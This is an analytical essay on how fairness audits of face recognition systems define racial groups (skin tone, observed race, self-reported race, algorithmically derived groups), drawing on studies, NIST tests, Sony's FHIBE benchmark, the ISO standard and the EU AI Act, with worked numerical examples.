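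Banks and hospitals that have no photographs or self-reports often infer race from names and addresses. *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?* (Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which starts with the racial mix of people who share a surname and adjusts it for where the person lives. Say 40% of the people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White, and a Black American is three times as likely as a White American to live in a certain neighbourhood. The odds that someone with that name and address is Black are 0.4 × 3 to 0.6 × 1, or 2 to 1, which gives an estimated probability of 67%.

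The method assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race, which is often untrue. It is also less accurate for Black and Native American people than for White, Hispanic and Asian people. Cheng and colleagues tested alternatives on the records of 5.18 million patients who had reported their own race. A more flexible model using the same names and places did better, mainly for minority groups. Adding more than 1,000 details such as diagnoses, allergies and insurance hardly helped, and the inferred race was still noisy.

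Mistakes of this kind can make a measured gap too large as well as too small. For example, half of a bank's Black customers might live in mostly Black neighbourhoods, have older phones and fail a face check 5% of the time. The other half live elsewhere and fail 1% of the time, as White customers do. The true gap is 2 percentage points, but if the method recognises only the first half as Black, the measured gap is 4. The earlier guarantee that the wrong grouping can only shrink a gap does not hold here, because the mislabelled customers differ from the rest of their group.

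### What happens to gaps in surveys

In survey data, the choice of racial measure can change the size of an estimated gap. *How Racial Measures Affect the Estimation of Racial Inequality* (Rademakers and van Hoorn, 2024) compares White respondents with everyone else on income, home ownership and employment, using the long-running US survey of young people whose interviewers also recorded race. It groups the same 6,670 people in four ways, by self-reported and by interviewer-assigned race, each recorded early in the survey and again in 1998. The share counted as people of colour ranged from 30.7% to 38.4%, and an estimated gap could be more than 40% larger with one measure than with another. Most of the difference was between self-reported and assigned race.

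Howell and Emerson (2017), in *So What "Should" We Use?*, asked which of five measures best predicted household income, education and self-rated health in a 2006 national survey. Contexts' *Measuring Race to Measure Inequality* describes the five:

- the census categories, which do not treat Hispanic as a race
- the census categories with Hispanic added
- a "pentagon" of White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and Native American
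- a three-way division into Whites, "Honorary Whites" and "Collective Black"
- a skin colour rating

The pentagon did best overall and skin colour worst. Contexts takes this to suggest that these inequalities are tied to racial group membership rather than physical appearance.

The result gives some support to that reading, but it has other possible explanations. A category such as Hispanic or Asian carries information about migration, language and schooling that skin colour mostly lacks, and all of these affect income. Skin colour ratings also contain error, which makes them weaker predictors, as in the regression above. Skin colour could therefore rank last in a survey even if appearance had a substantial effect.

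The pentagon's success may not carry over to other data either. Williams-Baron and Saperstein found no single best measure in the survey that Rademakers and van Hoorn used, and they report that putting all Hispanic respondents into one category, as the pentagon does, rarely gave the best fit.

None of these outcomes resembles a false non-match. Income reflects decades of treatment by people who knew a person's name, accent and family, whereas a camera only records reflected light for a fraction of a second. Howell and Emerson's ranking is therefore no reason for an auditor of face recognition to discard skin tone.

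### Cutting a continuous skin tone into groups

An auditor who chooses skin tone still has to draw a line between light and dark, and the gap depends on where that line falls. In the worked example, suppose the 4% failure rate for dark skin is an average of 7% for the darkest 425 people and 1% for the other 425. The usual division still gives a gap of 3 points. Separating the darkest 425 from everyone else gives a gap of 6 points, because the rest of the dark group fails at the same 1% rate as the light group.

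Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, let the data decide where the lines go. For a chosen number of groups, their method searches for the division that makes the groups' outcomes differ as much as possible, giving more weight to larger groups. With two groups, the quantity it maximises is

π(1 − π) × (gap)²,

where π is the share of people in one of the groups. For the usual line in the example, that is 0.425 × 0.575 × 3² = 2.2. For the line around the darkest 425 people, it is 0.2125 × 0.7875 × 6² = 6.0, so the method would choose the second line.

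The weighting keeps the method from singling out a few people whose results are extreme by chance. But it can make the method miss a small group with a serious problem. If the system failed the ten people with the darkest skin 11% of the time and everyone else 1% of the time, separating those ten from the rest would score only 0.5.

Other measures for continuous attributes avoid groups and calculate how strongly skin tone and the outcome are related. Shilova and colleagues object that these measures do not show who is affected. A single number for the whole range would not distinguish a steady rise in errors from a sudden jump among the darkest faces.

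They tested their method on two large collections of face photographs, CelebA and FFHQ, and estimated skin tone with a commercial program designed to approximate instrument readings. The divisions the method found revealed more varied patterns than preset groups did, and for a given model these divisions were much the same across both collections. This stability matters because any method that searches for the largest differences will find some that are due only to chance, as probably happened with the smallest of Yucer and colleagues' 43 groups.

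### When the metrics themselves disagree

Two auditors who agree on the grouping variable can still reach different conclusions by using different metrics. For example, the original system fails 4% of dark-skinned people and 1% of light-skinned people, while a cheaper one fails 8% and 4%. The original is fairer when measured by the gap between groups (3 percentage points against 4), but the cheaper one is fairer when measured by the ratio (2 against 4), even though it fails both groups more often.

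*Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (2022) compared two proposed fairness measures using the error rates of 126 algorithms, and reported that no international standard for measuring fairness in biometric systems existed at the time. The International Organization for Standardization has since published one, ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024. According to *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), testers following the standard should report gaps and ratios in false match and false non-match rates for each group, but the standard does not prescribe a single overall score.

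That paper also describes scores that NIST proposed before the standard. One divides the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. This formula is more elaborate, but its result still depends on the grouping variable. For the false non-match rate in the worked example, the score is 4 / √(4 × 1) = 2.0 by skin tone and 3.4 / √(3.4 × 1.15) = 1.7 by self-classified race.

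The standard also recommends one threshold for everyone. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) follows this advice and discourages the older practice of choosing the best threshold for each group separately, which makes systems look fairer than they are. If one group's similarity scores are all 0.05 higher than another's, a threshold 0.05 higher for that group makes the error rates equal. The audit then shows no gap, but the gap remains at an airport gate, which uses one threshold and has no information about which group a traveller belongs to.

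Two 2026 works report that face recognition metrics disagree. Alsayed compared metrics for two well-known recognition models and found persistent disagreement, using an index designed for the purpose. This is weak evidence, partly because Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names, which is acceptable for studying how metrics behave but not for drawing conclusions about race. Some of the published figures are also impossible. A group with a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 3% must have an accuracy between 95% and 97%, but Alsayed reports 90%.

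In the same figures, the four groups rank in the same order from best to worst on accuracy and both error rates. The index, as defined, does not account for higher values being better for accuracy but worse for error rates. Applied to these figures without reversing accuracy, it comes to about 0.9, close to the reported 1.0 to 1.1. With accuracy reversed, it falls to 0.02. Much of the reported disagreement may therefore come from the index.

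Fime worked with academic partners on *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems*, which evaluated 19 metrics under varied real-world conditions. It found that the metrics can lead to different conclusions and that the right one depends on the type of bias. Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, draws from it that no single metric is reliable. Fime sells testing services for payment and identity technology, so it has an interest in audits being complicated, but simple arithmetic with gaps and ratios leads to the same conclusion. With 19 metrics and three grouping variables, an auditor could produce 57 results for one system at a single threshold, and a company could choose a favorable one to publish.

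## Which dimension an audit should use

The auditor should choose the grouping variable based on the question the audit is meant to answer. Some of the disagreement about which variable to use arises because people have different questions in mind. If the auditor makes the choice before the test, a company has less chance to publish only its best result.

Some audits don't need racial groups. Hanna and colleagues give the example of predictive policing, in which software forecasts crime from past police records. A survey of 13 American jurisdictions found that in nine, the software had used records made while the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. That is a reason for concern even before anyone compares error rates. Faults in a face recognition system are rarely so visible from the outside, so its auditors usually have to compare groups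 of people.

### Grouping by phenotype

Phenotype is the dimension closest to what a computer vision system receives. A camera that underexposes dark skin does so regardless of the race a person reports. When an audit finds a gap between phenotype groups, engineers can check physical and technical causes such as the lamp, the exposure setting or the face detector. Physical measurements such as colormeter readings also mean the same thing across countries, whereas students in Japan and Sweden sorted identical faces into different races. Hanna and colleagues credit *Gender Shades* with a marked shift towards phenotype groups in computer vision audits.

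In practice, audits by phenotype usually measure only skin tone, which can hide a problem that affects one racial group. Kärkkäinen and Joo found that skin colour did not help distinguish East Asian faces from White ones. Suppose a system falsely matches 10 in 10,000 pairs of East Asian people and 1 in 10,000 pairs of White people, and the test has equal numbers of each kind of pair. An audit that combines them as "lighter" faces gets a rate of 5.5 in 10,000. If the rate for "darker" faces is the same, the audit finds no gap.

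Measuring more features, such as eyelids, noses and lips, leads towards physiognomy, the old practice of reading character from faces, which helped to promote scientific racism and eugenics. For this reason, Hanna and colleagues warn against building categories from facial landmarks. Their example is Diversity in Faces, a dataset in which IBM labelled the dimensions and proportions of people's faces. They fear that researchers will end up using such measurements to predict individual characteristics and psychological states.

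The warning creates a difficulty because false matches seem to depend more on facial features than on skin tone, so an auditor who never measures those features may never find the cause. But measuring eyelids to explain why a system confuses two people implies nothing about their character. The main danger is that someone else will reuse the measurements. An auditor can reduce that risk by measuring only features with a plausible link to the error and by not publishing the measurements alongside the faces.

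Even a complete set of measurements would leave out what people use a system for. *Race and Computer Vision* (Monea, 2019) describes Polaroid's ID-2 camera, which had a button that made the flash about 40% brighter to capture dark skin properly. A phenotype audit would have counted this as an improvement. South Africa's apartheid government used the camera for the passbooks that Black people had to carry in White areas. Comparing error rates by race would not have exposed this use either, but the phenotype audit is especially misleading here because the better portraits served the discrimination.

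### Grouping by observed race

Much of the harm from an image system comes from what people do with its output. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* cites the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition system produced thousands of false matches, according to the Federal Trade Commission. A shop employee who receives an alert decides whether to follow the customer, ask them to leave or do nothing. The employee probably doesn't know what race the customer would report on a census form, and responds to the race they think they see.

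Suppose a system wrongly flags 10 in every 1,000 innocent customers in each racial group. Staff act on eight of every ten of these alerts when they see the customer as Black, and on four of every ten otherwise. An audit of the software alone would find no gap, but innocent customers seen as Black are twice as likely to face a false accusation. To find this disparity, an audit has to group customers by observed race and cover the staff as well as the software.

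The main objection is that auditors usually have labels from annotators rather than the employee's judgement. The annotators may live in another country, and they choose from a list somebody else wrote. A race classifier trained on such labels is even further removed from the people whose behaviour matters. An audit that uses these labels may only show how the system's errors vary across the annotators' categories.

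Choosing better observers would solve part of this problem. For a police system, the auditor could recruit officers from the force that will use it, show them the pictures under realistic conditions and record every vote, not only the majority's. Benthall and Haynes (2019), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, recommend that every racial label in a dataset come with a note of who assigned it, when and in what circumstances. They argue that a label records an event, so nobody should treat it as the truth about a person. With those notes, a reader could at least check whether the audit's observers resemble the people who will act on the results.

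### Grouping by self-reported race

Asking people their race avoids guessing, which can offend or distress them when the guess is wrong. It also gives the auditor categories that match a census or health survey, so the results can be compared with figures on who lives in a city or uses a service. If a public body wants to know whether its system fails Black residents more often than White ones, the obvious way to group residents is by their own answers.

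The right dimension for an audit may not be the one the camera records. In the previous section's worked example, skin tone caused all the failures, and the gap was 3 percentage points between skin-tone groups but 2.25 between groups based on self-classified race. An engineer who took 2.25 points as the effect of skin tone would underestimate the fault. But that figure correctly answers the public body's question, because Black people in that sample did fail 2.25 points more often.

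Self-reports can also be false. Sony AI found this when it paid people around the world for photographs of themselves (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025, *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*). The recruiting companies offered more money to groups that were hard to find, which gave people a reason to claim they belonged to those groups. The researchers removed 3,848 images that they suspected did not show the person who submitted them. They then checked 400 of the remaining participants by hand and found pictures of 14 of them online. Paying everyone the same would remove the incentive to misreport group membership, but it would make some groups harder to recruit.

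### Groups found by an algorithm

Benthall and Haynes are uneasy about using existing racial categories because doing so helps to perpetuate them, but they also think a system that ignores race will reproduce racial inequality. They propose letting an algorithm find "race-like" groups in patterns of segregation.

The method starts with a list of yes-or-no facts about each person, covering phenotype, social class and national origin. The algorithm adds up the lists of everyone in a neighbourhood and finds the combination of facts that varies most between neighbourhoods (the first principal component). Each person gets a score on that combination, and a cut-off divides people into groups. A fairness test can then use these groups in place of race. Benthall and Haynes also sketch a version for social networks, which uses pairs of connected people instead of neighbourhoods.

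Suppose dark-skinned people make up 90% of one neighbourhood and 10% of another, while half the residents of each were born abroad. The algorithm would group people by skin tone, because the neighbourhoods differ in skin tone but not in birthplace. If only birthplace differed, it would group them by birthplace instead. Because the groups depend on the city, an auditor doesn't have to apply American categories in a country where they make little sense.

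Hanna and colleagues agree that fairness researchers have paid too little attention to where racial categories come from, and they like the idea of fitting the measure to a particular inequality. But they think it would be a "grave error" to replace race with the algorithm's groups. Race still affects how people treat one another, and measuring something else doesn't address that. Groups derived from housing segregation may also mean little in a study of policing, schools or employment. And people will probably read race-like groups as races anyway. Customers of genetic testing companies already read ancestry results this way, despite scientists' warnings.

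Benthall and Haynes had not built or tested their system, and they acknowledge that its groups might not correspond to anything recognisable as race. They suggest checking this against ascribed or self-reported race, so researchers would still have to collect racial labels at least once. The method also needs addresses and information about class, which auditors of face recognition can't get from a set of photographs. It seems better suited to auditing lenders or public services, where segregation can affect the outcome directly.

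Monea's critique describes what can happen when a company drops racial categories without replacing them, though it is not a reply to this proposal. In 2015 Google Photos, which sorts users' pictures automatically, labelled photographs of a Black software engineer and his girlfriend as gorillas. More than two years later, the magazine *WIRED* found that Google had removed the labels for gorillas and other apes. *WIRED* also uploaded more than 10,000 face pictures and searched for "black man" and "black woman". The program returned black-and-white photographs of people of the gender searched for, whatever their race.

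Monea argues that computer vision switches between making Blackness invisible and making it "hypervisible" by reducing it to skin, lips and hair. ImageNet, a collection of pictures that developers used to train many image systems, has examples of this hypervisibility. Monea found 1,286 pictures still available under its label for Black people, and 79 of them showed people in blackface, nearly all dressed as Zwarte Piet, a character in the Dutch Christmas tradition. A model trained on those pictures could learn to label people as Black because they are wearing face paint and a wig.

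The link to Google's mistake is less certain. Monea infers it from the fact that Google had trained the underlying algorithm on ImageNet, but a Google engineer said at the time that the software had failed to detect a face in the pictures. Monea also defines race by phenotype, despite criticizing others for reducing one to the other. In the essay, "black" refers to people with Fitzpatrick types V and VI, which leaves out light-skinned African Americans and includes dark-skinned people from South India.

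### Several measures at once

Hanna and colleagues recommend collecting more than one measure of race where possible. They also ask researchers to explain their categories, how they assigned people to them and why, and to treat the measurement of race as a research problem in its own right. They warn against reducing race to phenotype, but they accept grouping people by phenotype if researchers state that they are doing so. They don't regard it as a complete solution.

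With more than one measure, an auditor can use one to test an explanation suggested by another. If Black people have more failed matches but the gap disappears among people with the same measured skin lightness, the camera is a likely cause. If the gap remains, the auditor should look at other features, how staff took the photographs, or errors in the lightness readings.

Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, offers a form called CIRCSheets for explaining racial categories. It covers who decides a person's category, what happens to people who choose more than one, which country's ideas of race the categories reflect, and the annotators' backgrounds. Mickel tried it on the COMPAS data about American defendants and had to mark many answers as unclear.

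To show why this matters, Mickel trained several simple models to predict reoffending, using different groups of defendants. Four of the training sets could be described as "White and non-White", although their non-White defendants were all Black, all Hispanic, or a mixture. Overall accuracy barely changed, staying between 67.7% and 68.0%. But the models wrongly predicted reoffending for 34.8% to 41.0% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, depending on the training set. For Hispanic defendants who did not reoffend, the range was 15.8% to 22.8%, although the percentages imply a difference of only four people. A reader who knew only that a dataset was "White and non-White" could not anticipate either difference.

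Each measure an audit collects is another sensitive fact about a person, and people who agreed to have their picture tested may not have agreed to have strangers judge their race. Combining several measures also makes the groups small. Sony's dataset has 1,234 combinations of age group, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, and half of them contain nine images or fewer. If a system fails on 4% of images in such a group, a test on nine independent images has a 69% chance of showing no failures.

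Auditors often need only report results for each measure separately, and combine two when testing a particular explanation. They can also collect the extra measures from a smaller sample of people who have agreed to it, to learn how the measures relate to one another.

### What Sony's benchmark found

Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) is the most thorough attempt so far to put much of this advice into practice. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories, all of whom consented and can withdraw their pictures. According to Hutiri and Hoag's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, the people pictured reported their own ancestry, age, pronouns and nationality. They also reported both their natural skin tone and their apparent skin tone in each image, so the dataset distinguishes a person's skin tone from how it looks in a photo.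 Annotators outlined faces and bodies and judged the position of the head.

The people who checked the labels could add their own judgement of apparent skin tone if they disagreed, but could not overwrite the original. They did not check ancestry against the pictures. Xiang and colleagues chose ancestry over race because racial categories differ between countries. FHIBE therefore has no labels for observed race, and an auditor who wants to study how bystanders treat people would have to add them. Nobody measured skin with an instrument, so the skin tone labels may be affected by how people see themselves.

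The researchers tested existing models on eight tasks, including finding faces and checking whether two pictures show the same person. Groups defined by both skin tone and ancestry had much larger disparities than groups defined by only one of them. Some increase is inevitable when researchers divide people more finely. If a group with error rate *r* consists of two subgroups with rates *r*₁ and *r*₂, and *w* is the share of people in the first, then

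*r* = *wr*₁ + (1 − *w*)*r*₂,

so at least one subgroup does as badly as the whole group or worse. The distance between the best and worst groups can grow or stay the same, but it can't shrink, and small groups add extreme results by chance.

The more specific results are better evidence because the researchers used only groups of at least ten people and applied a strict test of statistical significance. The face detector RetinaFace did worst on people of African ancestry who used he/him pronouns and had skin type II, the second-lightest of six. An audit by skin tone alone would have grouped them with light-skinned people of all other ancestries. Another detector, MTCNN, did best on people of African ancestry with the same skin type who used she/her pronouns. Neither ancestry nor skin tone would have predicted both results.

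FHIBE also shows that a good grouping variable is not enough. Models that find people in pictures did better on people with darker skin in FHIBE but better on people with lighter skin in FACET, an older dataset. One model's accuracy depended on how much of the body was visible, and it showed no significant difference by skin tone when only pictures showing most of the body were compared. Both datasets grouped people by skin tone, so the opposite results probably came from differences in the pictures.

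Some of the harms reported in FHIBE have little to do with the camera. The researchers asked BLIP-2, a vision-language model, what crime the person pictured had committed, although nothing in the pictures suggested one. It gave toxic answers more often for people with African or Asian ancestry and for people with darker skin. Better lighting would not obviously fix this, because the model seems to have learned stereotypes about how people look. Labels for observed race would help show which stereotypes the pictures trigger.

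Few auditors could afford to repeat the project. Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 images and published roughly a third of them. It spent another $450,000 on checking, legal work and a data platform. The total comes to about $74 per published image, not counting the time of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. The project also excluded residents of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington, probably because of state privacy laws.

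### How government tests define groups

NIST has defined groups in more than one way. For mugshots, its report on face recognition tests (NIST, 2019) divided results into Black and White women and men, using the biographical records that came with the pictures. The race given in an American police record may be the person's own answer, an officer's judgement or a copy from another document, according to Hanna and colleagues, and a person's recorded race can change between records in the same jurisdiction. The label "Black" in those results therefore doesn't correspond to a single known dimension.

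NIST's current tables use region of birth instead. For tests that compare two pictures, NIST divides people by five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. To count false matches, it pairs different people of the same sex, age group and region. For tests that search a database, it uses two sexes and four regions: Eastern Europe, West Africa, South Asia and East Asia. NIST says it has no detailed records of ethnicity, so it uses country of birth as a proxy. It chose countries with little recent migration from other continents, which excluded the United States, Britain and France.

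Place of birth is not one of Roth's six dimensions, although it comes closest to ancestry. NIST declined to combine the regions into continents because this would mix people with different phenotypes, so its groups stand in for both ethnicity and phenotype. That proxy is reasonable for people born in Nigeria or Japan, but a police force in Chicago can't get an error rate for Black Americans from these groups.

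The tables do show what an audit by skin tone could miss. For one algorithm, searches for East Asian women who were not in the database returned a false match about 200 times as often as searches for East European women. For West African women, the figure was about 19 times. But the database contained 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and only 10,675 West African women, and a larger group offers more chances for a mistake. If false matches come mostly from a woman's own group and rise in proportion to its size, the adjusted ratios are about

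200 × 27,994 / 94,115 ≈ 60 for East Asian women

19 × 27,994 / 10,675 ≈ 50 for West African women.

On this rough estimate, the algorithm had almost equal difficulty telling women apart within each group, and the make-up of the database caused most of the difference between 200 and 19. An audit that divided women into lighter and darker would probably have put the East Asian and East European women together. Gaps this large are not inevitable, since NIST's slides also show an algorithm whose rate for every group was at most three times its rate for East European women. But in September, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that demographic disparities remained in the tests that compare two pictures.

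British police forces record both officer-defined ethnicity, which is a form of observed race, and self-defined ethnicity, which is self-classified race. Anyone relying on the Home Office's tests of police face searches needs to check which record the testers used to group people. Officer-defined groups would show whether the errors fall on people whom the police see as Black, while self-defined groups would allow a comparison with the census.

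### What the standard and the law require

According to NIST, the international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024 requires two summary measures: the geometric-mean score from the previous section and the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The Gini coefficient is 0 when every group has the same error rate and approaches 1 as the errors concentrate in a few groups. Grother (2022), in *Summarizing Demographic Differentials*, had identified the standard, then unfinished, as the place to standardise NIST's measures. Neither the geometric-mean score nor the Gini coefficient determines which groups the tester should use.

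In the European Union, the law also limits how an auditor may obtain the groups. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, bans systems that categorise individuals from biometric data, such as their faces, to infer their race. The ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets. A researcher labelling a lawful set of test pictures may therefore be exempt, but a shop could not use a race classifier to sort its customers. The ban does not mention skin colour, so measuring skin tone to test a camera seems to fall outside it, although using the measurement to infer someone's race would presumably be banned.

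A separate provision lets providers of high-risk AI systems use sensitive data, including racial or ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, delete it once they have corrected the bias and record why they needed it. The provision covers only providers, so an outside auditor would need another legal basis. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the provision to more organisations and systems, so an auditor should check the current wording before collecting any sensitive data.

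These rules make it harder to collect every measure just in case, and give auditors another reason to start from the question:

| Audit question | Dimension to use |
|---|---|
| Does the camera or face detector fail people with dark skin? | Phenotype, with skin lightness measured by an instrument |
| Does the software fail on faces that are dark in the picture? | Apparent skin tone |
| Which features lead the system to confuse two people? | Phenotype, including eyelids, nose and lips as well as skin |
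| Do staff treat people differently after an alert because of how they look? | Appearance-based observed race, judged by people like the staff |
| Does treatment change after staff have spoken to the person? | Interaction-based observed race |
| Do errors fall more often on a group that official statistics recognise? | Self-classified race, with the same categories as the statistics |
| Why does a racial gap exist? | Self-classified race and phenotype together, with observed race if people's judgements could affect the result |
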